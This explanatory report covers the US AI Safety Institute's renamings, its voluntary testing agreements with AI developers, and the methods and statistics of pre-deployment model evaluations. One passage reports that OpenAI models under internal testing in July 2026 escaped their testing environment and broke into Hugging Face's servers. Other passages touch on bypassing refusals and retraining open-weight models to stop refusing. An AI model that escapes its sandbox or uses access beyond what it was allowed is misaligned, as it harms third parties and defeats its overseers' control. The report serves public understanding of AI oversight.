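# The US AI Safety Institute and its successors: agreements with AI developers and model evaluations

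## What the center is and how its task has changed

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small US government office that tests advanced AI models and writes guidance on how to test them. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. The office began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name in autumn 2026. It is best known for examining models before their public release, which it has done since 2024 under agreements with developers. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were the first to sign.

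NIST is a measurement agency, not a regulator. It calibrates instruments, runs time services and supplies reference materials that laboratories use to check their work. Its AI guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110* (2024), a one-page account of that guidance, invites developers and users to apply the guidelines and suggest revisions but requires neither. An office within NIST does not license models, so its evaluators can report their findings to the developer or publish them, but they cannot themselves keep a model off the market.

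### Models, evaluations and safeguards

These models are large trained programs of the kind behind chatbots. The most capable ones at any given time are called frontier models. Models improve quickly, so a frontier model from 2024 is ordinary two years later.

An evaluation is a test that shows how a model performs on given tasks and how it compares with other models. Evaluators often use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Because the tasks stay the same, a new model's score can be compared with an old one's. A biology benchmark might consist of questions about laboratory procedures with known answers. A hacking benchmark might consist of programs with planted flaws, which the model must break into to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

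For a task like the hacking one, a model has to open files, run commands, read the results and try something else when its first idea fails. Evaluators therefore run it as an agent, which means they connect it to software tools and let it work in a loop, using each result to decide its next step. NIST describes agents as systems that can automate complex tasks on behalf of users. An agent's performance depends on its tools and instructions as well as on the model, so a model that looks weak in a chat window may do much better with good tools.

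The center regularly runs two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it. A safeguard evaluation measures how well the model and the developer's filters resist a person who asks for harmful help and keeps trying after a refusal. Neither result means much without the other. Getting past a model's refusals hardly matters if the model knows little about pathogens, but if it knows a great deal, the refusals and filters may be most of what prevents a malicious user from getting useful instructions. These safeguards also work only while the developer controls the model. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a user can leave out the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing.

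### The founding in 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the order behind the institute, on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and a later president can revoke it. This one gave NIST 270 days to produce several sets of guidelines. The *Section-by-Section Summary* by Brownstein, a US law firm, lists among them an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing what AI systems can do.

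Two days after the signing, the Commerce Department announced that NIST would set up an institute to support this work. *US to launch its own AI safety institute* (Sandle and Shepardson, 2023), a Reuters article, reported that the institute would evaluate known and emerging risks of frontier models. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, told the academics and company representatives in the audience that she would almost certainly call on many of them to take part. A year later, the department put the membership of the resulting consortium at about 280.

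Two earlier developments shaped the plan. Britain had its own AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), and the department intended the two institutes to align their work from the start. In July 2023, Raimondo had also joined Biden at the White House to announce voluntary safety and security commitments that she had helped secure from leading American AI companies. The institute's later access to unreleased models also depended on the companies' consent.

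The institute's first tasks were broad. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists standards for the safety, security and testing of models, standards for authenticating AI-generated content (showing where an image, recording or text came from), and testing environments in which researchers could study emerging risks and address known harms. Akin's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a law firm's note on the same announcement, also lists work against algorithmic discrimination and on AI that preserves privacy.

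In May 2024 the institute published a strategic vision. Its two principles, as summarized by the US Department of Commerce, were that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The vision still covered a wide range of risks, including threats to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) by ANSI, the private body that coordinates American standards.

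### From safety institute to CAISI

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A second order that month directed the president's advisers to immediately review all agency policies, regulations and other actions taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

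The institute plainly fell within the review. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes it as a creation of Biden's order, so one might have expected the revocation to end it. According to the 2023 announcement, however, the Commerce Department was to establish the institute, through NIST, to support duties that the order had given the department. Whatever the legal position, US AISI survived the revocation and kept its name for more than four months.

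On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Secretary of Commerce, announced the conversion to CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." This description of the institute is hard to follow, since NIST's guidelines were not binding. The list of tasks below the quotation shows more clearly what the administration wanted. The table compares that list with the tasks of 2023 and 2024, as described by the Commerce Department, Akin and ANSI.

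| Subject | US AISI, 2023–24 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | National security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Standards and guidance | Safety, security and testing of models; authentication of AI-generated content | Security of AI systems; help for industry with voluntary standards |
| Discrimination and privacy | Work against algorithmic discrimination; AI that preserves privacy | No mention |
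| Relations with industry | Partnership with companies, academics and civil society | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators; main contact for industry within the government |
| Foreign models | No mention | Capabilities, adoption, security flaws and foreign influence |
| Other governments | Joint work with similar institutes in allied countries | Opposition to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology; US dominance of international standards |

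The word "safety" does not appear in any of CAISI's tasks. The department calls the risks that remain "demonstrable", presumably because a tester can give a model a hacking or biology task and observe the result. Harms that build up slowly across a population, such as discrimination in hiring, are hard to test this way. No task covers models that act against their own developers' intentions. The closest wording concerns "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden functions that a particular input can trigger.

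The largest addition to the center's task was work on foreign models. CAISI was to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track how widely foreign systems are adopted, and report on the state of international competition. The department named no adversary, but the center's assessments have covered models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Z.ai. Tests of American models before release mainly assess whether the models are dangerous, while comparisons with Chinese models also assess who is ahead. The center has a stake in that result because its task includes securing American dominance in standards.

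The department also kept CAISI within NIST, limited it to unclassified evaluations, and told it to develop methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan added an instruction to collaborate with leading American developers, according to NIST.

### Two readings of the 2025 change

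Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, welcomed the announcement. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, who called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and saw it as a sign of bipartisan support. Carson noted that the task list still included model evaluation and attention to security flaws and risks. He also said lawmakers should make sure CAISI had the resources and authority it needed.

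Other reports focused on what had been dropped. Robertson wrote in The Verge's *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute* that the department was shifting the body's focus away from overall safety. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* contrasted the new mandate with an earlier concern for risks to American consumers and the labor market. MeriTalk's report took a middle view, noting the removal of "safety" from the name but interpreting Lutnick to mean that safety concerns would remain alongside a greater emphasis on innovation.

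Carson's reading better describes the testing of frontier models. The institute's staff already knew the risks that Lutnick named. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), a list from the last months of the Biden administration, records that US AISI had just asked for public comment on the responsible development and use of AI models in chemistry and biology. The institute was also already testing models before release, so the mandate of June 2025 would have looked familiar to anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI who arranged such tests.

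The new mandate dropped discrimination, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated images, along with the general commitment to public safety and individual rights. It is less clear how much work was lost in practice, because the tasks listed in the founding announcement may never have had many staff. The British institute had also dropped the word "safety" from its name, becoming the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before Lutnick's statement.

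Cooperation with other countries on measurement also evidently continued despite the instruction to resist foreign regulation. NIST lists later work that CAISI did jointly with UK AISI, and a set of key practices from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

### The order on "super intelligence"

The second renaming came out of President Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces it to July 2025, when Trump said at the launch of the AI Action Plan that he could not stand the term. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that American documents would say "super intelligence" from then on. A week later, on 29 September, he signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the executive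 branch must use "super intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law permits, and must not acknowledge the older terms "in any applicable setting".

In the order, "SI" includes everything that federal law already defines as AI, as the law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. That definition covers a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set, so a simple recommendation program can qualify. Researchers have generally used "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a still hypothetical system that far surpasses people at nearly everything. The order sets no such threshold, so CAISSI's name does not mean that the center deals only with some new and more powerful class of machine.

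That definition may change. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new one for Congress. Only Congress can put it into the statute. Wiley also warned that federal terms could increasingly differ from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programs. This is a practical nuisance for a center that is supposed to lead the writing of international standards, since the other parties still say "AI".

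NIST's general page on AI had been retitled *Super intelligence* by the day after the signing. The US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* explains that the department is updating its communications "as directed". The center became CAISSI that autumn, and its tasks barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the list of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable edit is that the center now works with "NIST staff" instead of the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. The list still includes the same three risks, the assessments of adversaries' systems and the opposition to foreign regulation.

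A more consequential order, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, had given NIST, the Treasury, the Defense Department and several other bodies 60 days to develop a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models to the government (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

Both names are still in use because the September order leaves earlier documents unchanged. CAISSI's own page still links to a "CAISI" assessment of a Chinese model from the summer of 2026. New publications follow the new rule. One is a draft on "SI-Driven Uplift", which means how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. NIST is taking public comments on the draft until 22 February 2027. Another publication sets out how developers should prepare for and respond to incidents during model training or evaluation.

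## The agreements with developers and what they provide

The center cannot require developers to hand over unreleased models, so it relies on written agreements to test them before release. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written statement of how two parties intend to cooperate, in August 2024. An MOU usually sets out a shared purpose and what each side expects to contribute, and either side can normally leave. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes both memoranda as "non-legally binding agreements". If that is right, a company that backs out of a test breaks no law and owes no damages, and the government cannot ask a court to make it hand over the model.

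Whether a memorandum is legally binding depends on more than its name. American courts look at what the parties wrote and whether they meant it to bind them, so one document can combine a loose promise to cooperate with an enforceable duty of confidentiality. A confidentiality clause would be unsurprising here, because a developer that gives outsiders access to an unreleased model puts its trade secrets at risk.

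### How an MOU differs from other legal forms

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory, such as NIST, and an outside party. Federal law lets the laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not pay its partner. The partner can contribute any of these, as well as money. The contract also settles who may own or use the resulting inventions, and the laboratory can keep results confidential for up to five years. A CRADA could require a developer to supply a model for study, which an MOU without legal force could not do.

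NIST's announcements of the testing agreements mention no payment in either direction. Under a procurement contract, the government pays for goods or services for its own use. A developer that sold the center a year's access to a model under such a contract would be in breach if it failed to provide that access.

The center does not issue licenses, which are official permission to do something the law otherwise forbids, such as exporting certain controlled technology. A developer could therefore publish a model before the center finished testing it, or after a worrying result, without breaking any term that NIST has announced.

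The word "agreement" covers several of these forms, so readers cannot reliably tell from it what the parties owe each other. In February 2025 US AISI made a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluates other companies' models. Scale's role was to help develop tests rather than submit a frontier model of its own. A CRADA suits this kind of joint development, but parties can also do it under an MOU, and which form they chose is not clear from the label "research agreement". The choice would matter mainly for who owns the test methods and how confidential the results are.

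### The memoranda of August 2024

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement of 29 August 2024, is the main public account of the first two memoranda. Each company signed its own memorandum, and NIST described both in the same words. Each "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

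This wording is less exact than a contract would be. A framework for receiving access falls short of a promise to give it. NIST also did not define "major". Developers often update their models and release smaller, cheaper versions, so a developer could in good faith consider an update minor while the evaluators considered it a new model. NIST mentioned no commitment by the companies to act on the feedback, or to explain why if they did not.

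UK AISI already had experience with pre-release testing, which its American counterpart was only about to begin. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, wrote on the day of the announcement that the work would build on UK AISI's earlier test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, conducted before the model's release that June. Jackson notes that the two governments had agreed in April to develop safety tests together, and FedScoop reported that the two institutes had an MOU of their own.

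FedScoop also compared the memoranda with the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had been collecting since 2023. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had accepted those commitments by August 2024. The memoranda went further because they let the government review the models. Outside evaluators can run a model themselves instead of relying on a company that has pledged careful testing to judge its own work.

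Both companies presented the arrangement as good for safety, and Clark told Jackson that it would help Anthropic find and reduce risks before wide deployment. The companies may also have been motivated by SB-1047, a bill on frontier models that California's legislature passed that same week. The bill carried penalties for violations, and OpenAI had objected to it in a letter to lawmakers. In a post quoted by SC Media, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement on "pre-release testing of our future models" and said it was important that this happen "at the national level". Jackson took the remark as a dig at California, which seems a fair reading, though Altman did not name the bill. The governor vetoed the bill a month later, and the memoranda stayed in force.

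### The agreements of May 2026 and the renegotiation

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the new agreements as covering model evaluation before release, assessment after release, and "targeted research" on frontier capabilities and the security of AI systems. By that date, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

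NIST added that "previously announced partnerships" had been renegotiated to reflect Secretary Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* took this to mean the deals with the three newcomers, while MeriTalk took it to mean the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk is almost certainly right, because a spokesperson also said that the partnerships with those two companies were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs," according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

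The spokesperson's words also show that the revised documents with Anthropic and OpenAI are still MOUs. NIST called the three newer documents simply "agreements", so their form is less certain. It gave no date for the renegotiation. Work with the original partners had continued under the name CAISI. NIST (2025) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had made concrete security improvements as a result of research and evaluations by the center and UK AISI.

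Industry groups liked the result. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, praised the center for bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis" and argued that the federal government should lead the evaluation of frontier models. Altman had expressed much the same preference in 2024, for federal testing without penalties.

### How the terms compare

The table compares NIST's two announcements. "No mention" means only that the announcement omits the subject, which the memorandum itself may still cover. The right-hand column most directly describes the agreements with the three newcomers. The updated memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are probably similar, but NIST has not described those two separately.

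| Subject | Announcement of August 2024 | Announcement of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Safety research and evaluation across "a range of risk areas" | National security capabilities and risks; security of AI systems; knowledge of international competition |
| Before release | Access to major new models | Evaluation before models become publicly available |
| After release | Continued access | Assessment after deployment |
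| Versions with weaker safeguards | No mention | Developers "frequently provide" them |
| Classified settings | No mention | The agreements support testing there |
| Research | Joint work on evaluation and on reducing risks | "Targeted research" on capabilities and security |
| Use of findings | Feedback to the companies on safety improvements, with UK AISI | Information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and a clearer understanding within government |
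| Who takes part | US AISI and the company, with UK AISI on feedback | CAISI and the company; evaluators from other agencies may join |

The narrower purpose follows the center's change of mandate in 2025. It gives the center a reason to test even harmless American models, because their scores add to what the government knows about international competition.

Testing in classified settings goes beyond the unclassified evaluations that Lutnick's June 2025 statement assigned to the center. With classified material, evaluators could check a model's answers against what the government knows about weapons, or test whether the model can reproduce attack methods that are not public. But outsiders cannot inspect the tasks, and a developer's own engineers may need clearances to see the full results. Nextgov/FCW reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments", but NIST wrote only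 that the agreements support such testing, which does not rule out unclassified tests.

A model that refuses to answer will score badly on a biology test whatever it knows, so evaluators can measure its knowledge properly only when the developer removes the refusals. NIST says that developers "frequently provide" versions with weaker safeguards, but this wording does not establish that they are required to. Some models evidently arrive with their safeguards intact, and NIST did not explain who decides. NIST did not mention such versions in 2024, but that does not show that the companies withheld them at that time.

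Testing after release changed the least. Both announcements provide for it, but neither gives a schedule. It lets the center retest a model after users find new ways to draw out its abilities or the developer changes its filters.

The group of people who may handle an unreleased model has grown. NIST's 2026 announcement mentions the TRAINS Taskforce, whose members are national security experts from several agencies and regularly give feedback on evaluations. Developers' results may therefore reach officials well outside NIST, a measurement agency. The taskforce dates from November 2024, three months after the first memoranda, so some of this growth happened while the center was still called US AISI. The announcement does not mention UK AISI. Joint work in 2025 shows that the British partnership outlasted the first renaming, but it is unclear whether the updated memoranda still provide for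 it.

### Unpublished texts and uncertain signatories

NIST does not appear to have published the text of any of these agreements. Outsiders know the terms from summaries by one of the parties and from remarks by the companies and government spokespeople. The summaries omit important details, such as how much notice a developer must give, how long the center may keep its access, who controls the results and how either side can end the arrangement.

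A lawsuit over AI testing is unlikely to fill this gap, because it concerns the White House's separate framework for reviewing models before release, which grew out of the executive order of 2 June 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had finalized the framework in August without releasing it. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, asks for the framework's full text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. The group sent its requests to two White House offices, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It did not send one to NIST, and its list of records does not include the center's memoranda, so these could remain unpublished even if the lawsuit succeeds completely.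 *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026), a sworn statement by the group's counsel, says that no agency had produced a document by 1 September.

The list of signatories is also uncertain beyond the five companies that NIST has named. In June 2026, Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026) cited a New York Times report that Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement to share its models for review. Officials had been pressing the company by email. Meta did not dispute that it had no agreement, and said it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon. Quartz (2026) reports that Ben Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, confirmed that the center approaches companies about voluntary agreements. There seems to have been no later report that Meta signed.

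That silence is weak evidence that Meta stayed out. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, so it might not announce a new partner either. Amazon also develops models and is not among the five, yet the Times counted Meta as the only major holdout. Either Amazon had an unannounced agreement, or the newspaper did not count it as a major developer.

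On 29 September 2026 the White House published an accord of voluntary safety commitments, but signing it does not show whether a developer has a testing agreement with the center. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House event but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft has a testing agreement with the center, while Meta, which signed the accord, has no known testing agreement.

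### Late, altered, refused and internal models

The limits of the agreements show when a developer withholds its finished model, delivers it late, or restricts the evaluators' work.

A company that gives access two days before release has still given access "prior to" release, and no minimum period is publicly known. The June executive order mentions a window of up to 30 days, but that window is part of the White House framework, and an upper limit does not guarantee the center a minimum. Two days may be enough to run a fixed set of questions, but it is unlikely to be enough to build good tools around an agent or to make a patient attempt to get past new safeguards. Because the agreements also cover released models, the center could finish its work after release, but by then the developer could no longer use the findings to decide whether to release.

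A company might also submit a version that differs from the one it later sells. This can happen without any intent to mislead, since developers often keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before release. Some differences are useful. A version without refusals is better for testing capabilities, but testing safeguards requires the filters customers will encounter, so a thorough evaluation may need two versions of the model. NIST has not mentioned any requirement that developers submit the final version or tell evaluators about changes made after testing. The center could repeat some tasks on the public model to look for a jump in ability, but the model might refuse to give the answers needed for the comparison.

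A company that has not signed an agreement has no legal obligation to the center, and if the memoranda are indeed non-binding, a signatory may also withhold a particular model. The order of 2 June did not change this, because, as Quartz points out, it created no mandatory license or preclearance. The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) described Meta as facing pressure but no penalty.

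The consequences of refusing are much less clear. Kass called the center's approaches to companies "standard practice", according to Herald Business, but the department that makes these requests also administers export controls. On 12 June 2026, less than two weeks before the news about Meta, it used those controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models. Anthropic found the order so hard to apply selectively that it switched the models off worldwide, and the department withdrew the controls on 30 June. The Next Web concluded that an invitation to submit models now looked like the milder end of a range of measures.

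This may be partly right, although no public evidence shows that officials threatened Meta with a similar order. Anthropic's case is also evidence against the idea that companies sign simply to stay out of trouble, because Anthropic had worked with the center since 2024 and its memorandum did not protect it. Companies also have to consider what they would disclose by signing. The Next Web notes that a firm investing as heavily as Meta has reasons to keep its newest designs to itself.

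The known terms apply least clearly to models that a developer uses only internally. The 2024 announcement ties access to public release, and the 2026 announcement refers to evaluation before models are publicly available, so a developer could argue that neither covers a model it never intends to release. Developers have nevertheless let the center test some models that NIST says "remain unreleased", though NIST did not specify whether those models were awaiting release or meant for internal use. NIST has also not mentioned any duty to tell the center that an internal model exists, which evaluators would need to know before they could ask for access.

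A model can do harm even if its developer never releases it. El-Mallawany recounts that in July 2026, models undergoing internal tests at OpenAI escaped their testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. OpenAI's agreement with the center was almost two years old by then, but its announced terms did not require OpenAI to let the center examine those models before the company ran its own tests.

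## How a pre-deployment test is run and what a score can show

When a developer gives the center access to an unreleased model, the evaluators have limited time to set up their tests, run them and interpret the results. US AISI and UK AISI described their procedure in a November 2024 technical report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on 22 October. The model is long out of date, but parts of the procedure were still in use a year later, when CAISI ran its evaluations in Inspect, the same open-source software, and used one of the same hacking benchmarks.

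### From trial runs to results

The two institutes tested the model independently and worked together on methods and interpretation. They began with trial runs on a development set, which contains practice tasks that do not count toward the score. Staff read the records of these runs to find anything that kept the model from performing as well as it could, such as a tool that crashed or an instruction that the model misinterpreted. They then repaired the prompts and test environments, ran the full set of tasks, and reviewed and wrote up the results. Anthropic received the initial findings before the release.

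The practice tasks have to differ from the scored ones. If an evaluator adjusts a prompt until the model does well on the scored tasks, the prompt may work on little else, and the score will then overstate how well the model can do on other tasks.

Most of the repairs were mundane. In the biology tests, US AISI gave the model a Python interpreter, which runs code. The model often made errors when passing text to the interpreter in trial runs, so staff changed the setup to prevent them. UK AISI discovered some faults only after running its full set of hacking tasks. Its Python tool was timing out, and the prompt did not name the machine the model was supposed to attack. Fixing these two faults raised the model's performance. In some other attempts, the model had found the right answer but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous, and staff counted those attempts as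 correct.

These corrections are reasonable, because the test is supposed to measure hacking, not formatting. But each is a judgment by the evaluator that changes the score, and a team with less time would have made fewer.

### The agent loop

For most of the practical tasks, the institutes ran the model as an agent that works in repeated steps until it finishes or reaches the step limit. At each step, the evaluators' software sends the model a prompt containing the task, a description of the available tools and a record of everything the agent has done so far. The model replies with some reasoning and a proposed action. The software turns the proposal into a command, runs it in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer where mistakes should do no harm outside) and adds the output to the record.

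A "capture the flag" challenge is a hacking task in which the model must find a hidden piece of text, called the flag. A UK AISI prompt might include only the flag's location and an instruction to find it. The model might start by requesting a web page, notice a login form, try a common attack on the form, read the error message and adjust the attack. The software can score the attempt automatically by checking whether the model submitted the right text.

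The agents could use a command line, a Python interpreter, tools for editing files, and a tool for submitting a solution. For hacking tasks they also had Ghidra, a tool for working out what a compiled program does without its source code. US AISI limited each hacking attempt to 100 messages and stopped any command that ran longer than three minutes. It found that cutting the message limit to 50 lowered Claude's success rate by less than 1%, while cutting it to 15 lowered it substantially. A somewhat higher limit would probably have helped this agent little, though a better-designed agent might have made more use of the extra messages.

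Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work on prompts, tools and agent design, because it brings out a model's best performance. Some of this work keeps the model from stopping early. For example, in US AISI's tests of AI development, where the agent had to improve a small machine learning model, the submission tool returned an error until the agent had used a third of its messages.

### Reference models and human baselines

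A score of 40% on a hacking benchmark is hard to interpret on its own. The institutes therefore tested released models for comparison: the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, though not every test included all three. GPT-4o and the older Claude had been public for months. If the new model does no better than they do, its release adds little to what attackers can already get, even if its score looks alarming.

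Comparisons with people are cruder. For the biology questions, US AISI had answers from human experts, but the experts could decline to answer and the models could not. The evaluators adjusted for this by giving the experts credit for each skipped question equal to the chance of guessing it correctly. For the hacking challenges, they knew how long the first team had taken in the original competition. According to the report, competitors are a rough proxy for typical human performance.

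### Pass@N

A model's output is partly random, so it may fail a task once and solve it on the next try. Evaluators can account for this by having the model attempt each task several times. Pass@N is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in N attempts, and Pass@1 is the average success rate on a single attempt.

Pass@1 and Pass@10 can differ widely. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each try and that the tries are independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 89%. On a benchmark made up of such tasks, the model would score 20% by Pass@1 and about 89% by Pass@10.

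Real benchmarks behave differently because their tasks vary in difficulty. US AISI gave Claude ten attempts at each of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public hacking benchmark. Claude solved eight challenges on every attempt, five on only some attempts, and 27 on none. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 26.5%. If every challenge had offered that same chance, Pass@10 would have been about 95%. It was 32.5%, or 13 of 40, because the extra attempts helped only with the five challenges of middling difficulty.

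Ten failures do not prove that a model cannot do a task. A model with a 5% chance of success per try will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, yet someone who has it try a hundred times is almost certain to get at least one success.

US AISI and UK AISI use Pass@N for tasks where a user can easily check whether the agent has succeeded. It suits an attacker looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer, where failed attempts use up only computing time. Pass@1 is the better guide when failures have serious consequences. A failed laboratory procedure can waste weeks of work and scarce materials, and a clumsy attempt to enter a company's network may alert its defenders.

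### The standard error

The report's charts show each average score with an error bar of one standard error. The evaluators calculate it by dividing the standard deviation of the model's per-task scores by the square root of N, the number of tasks.

Suppose a model solves 16 of 40 pass-or-fail tasks, or 40%. If each pass counts as 1 and each fail as 0, the standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6), about 0.49. Dividing this by √40 gives a standard error of about 0.077, or about 8 percentage points.

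Each task in such a set is worth 2.5 points. If another model solves 18 tasks, it leads by 5 points, but the standard error of the difference between two independent scores of about this size is about 11 points. By the usual convention, a gap has to be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant, which here means about 22 points, or nine tasks. That threshold is somewhat too strict when both models attempt the same tasks, because comparing them task by task removes the variation in difficulty that they share. Even so, a lead of one or two tasks is weak evidence that one model is better, and Claude's Pass@10 on Cybench trailed the best reference model's by one task.

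More attempts at the same 40 tasks would hardly shrink the error bar, which mainly reflects how the result might have changed with different tasks. Halving it would take about 160 tasks. According to Executive Gov, a trade publication, NIST's guidance has since distinguished "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is estimated performance on the broader population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is the relevant figure for anyone worried about hacking, since attackers have no particular interest in these 40 challenges. But Cybench took its challenges from four competitions rather than at random from all the systems that an attacker might target, so the error bar is at best a rough guide to performance in the outside world.

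### One model in three laboratories

The standard error also leaves out differences in how evaluators run a test. In October and November 2024, US AISI, UK AISI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute measured these differences by running the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the exercise. The network chose easy benchmarks because it wanted to learn about the process of joint testing, not about the model.

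On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore at first measured 89.9%, while the United States measured 96.4% and Britain 94.8%. The American and British standard errors were about half a point, so chance was unlikely to explain the differences. The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's output, and to limits on how much reasoning the model could write. After they corrected these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

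The three teams' results also differed on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The American team's score was 82.7, the Singaporean team's 77.5 and the British team's 73.3, on a scale that combines how many of the model's answers were right with how many of the right answers it found. The scores differed because US AISI had put more effort into prompting, not because of a programming mistake. It had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams had used basic prompts.

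US AISI also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples in the prompts were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

These results are a good argument for having more than one team run the same test. The two institutes that examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this only partly. They covered the same broad subjects, but UK AISI used 47 hacking tasks it had selected itself while US AISI used Cybench, so neither set of scores could directly confirm the other. The network has continued to work on common methods under its new name. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guidance document on best practice in July 2026.

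### From a score to a judgment of risk

US AISI and UK AISI did not say whether Anthropic should release Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a disclaimer, they warned readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether the system is "safe or appropriate for release". They called the findings preliminary and the assessment partial, and added that an updated version of the model might perform differently.

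A reader who wants to judge risk from the score therefore has to make several further assumptions, each open to objection: that the score shows the best the model can do, that it was achieved by doing the task as intended, that the model can do more than those already on the market, that the tasks resemble what an attacker would need to do, and that a person would get further with the model than without it.

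The premise that the tests show the model's best performance is the easiest to challenge. Evaluators with a few weeks will not discover every useful technique, and the report predicts that users will find more after release. UK AISI tried only one agent design for hacking. The institutes also spent far less on running the model than it would have cost to pay a person to do the tasks, so an attacker with a larger budget could probably get more out of it. In the biology tests, Claude and o1-preview did much better on questions about DNA and protein sequences when they had a Python interpreter, though it made no clear difference on questions about cloning. Without the interpreter, testers would have badly underestimated both models on the sequence questions.

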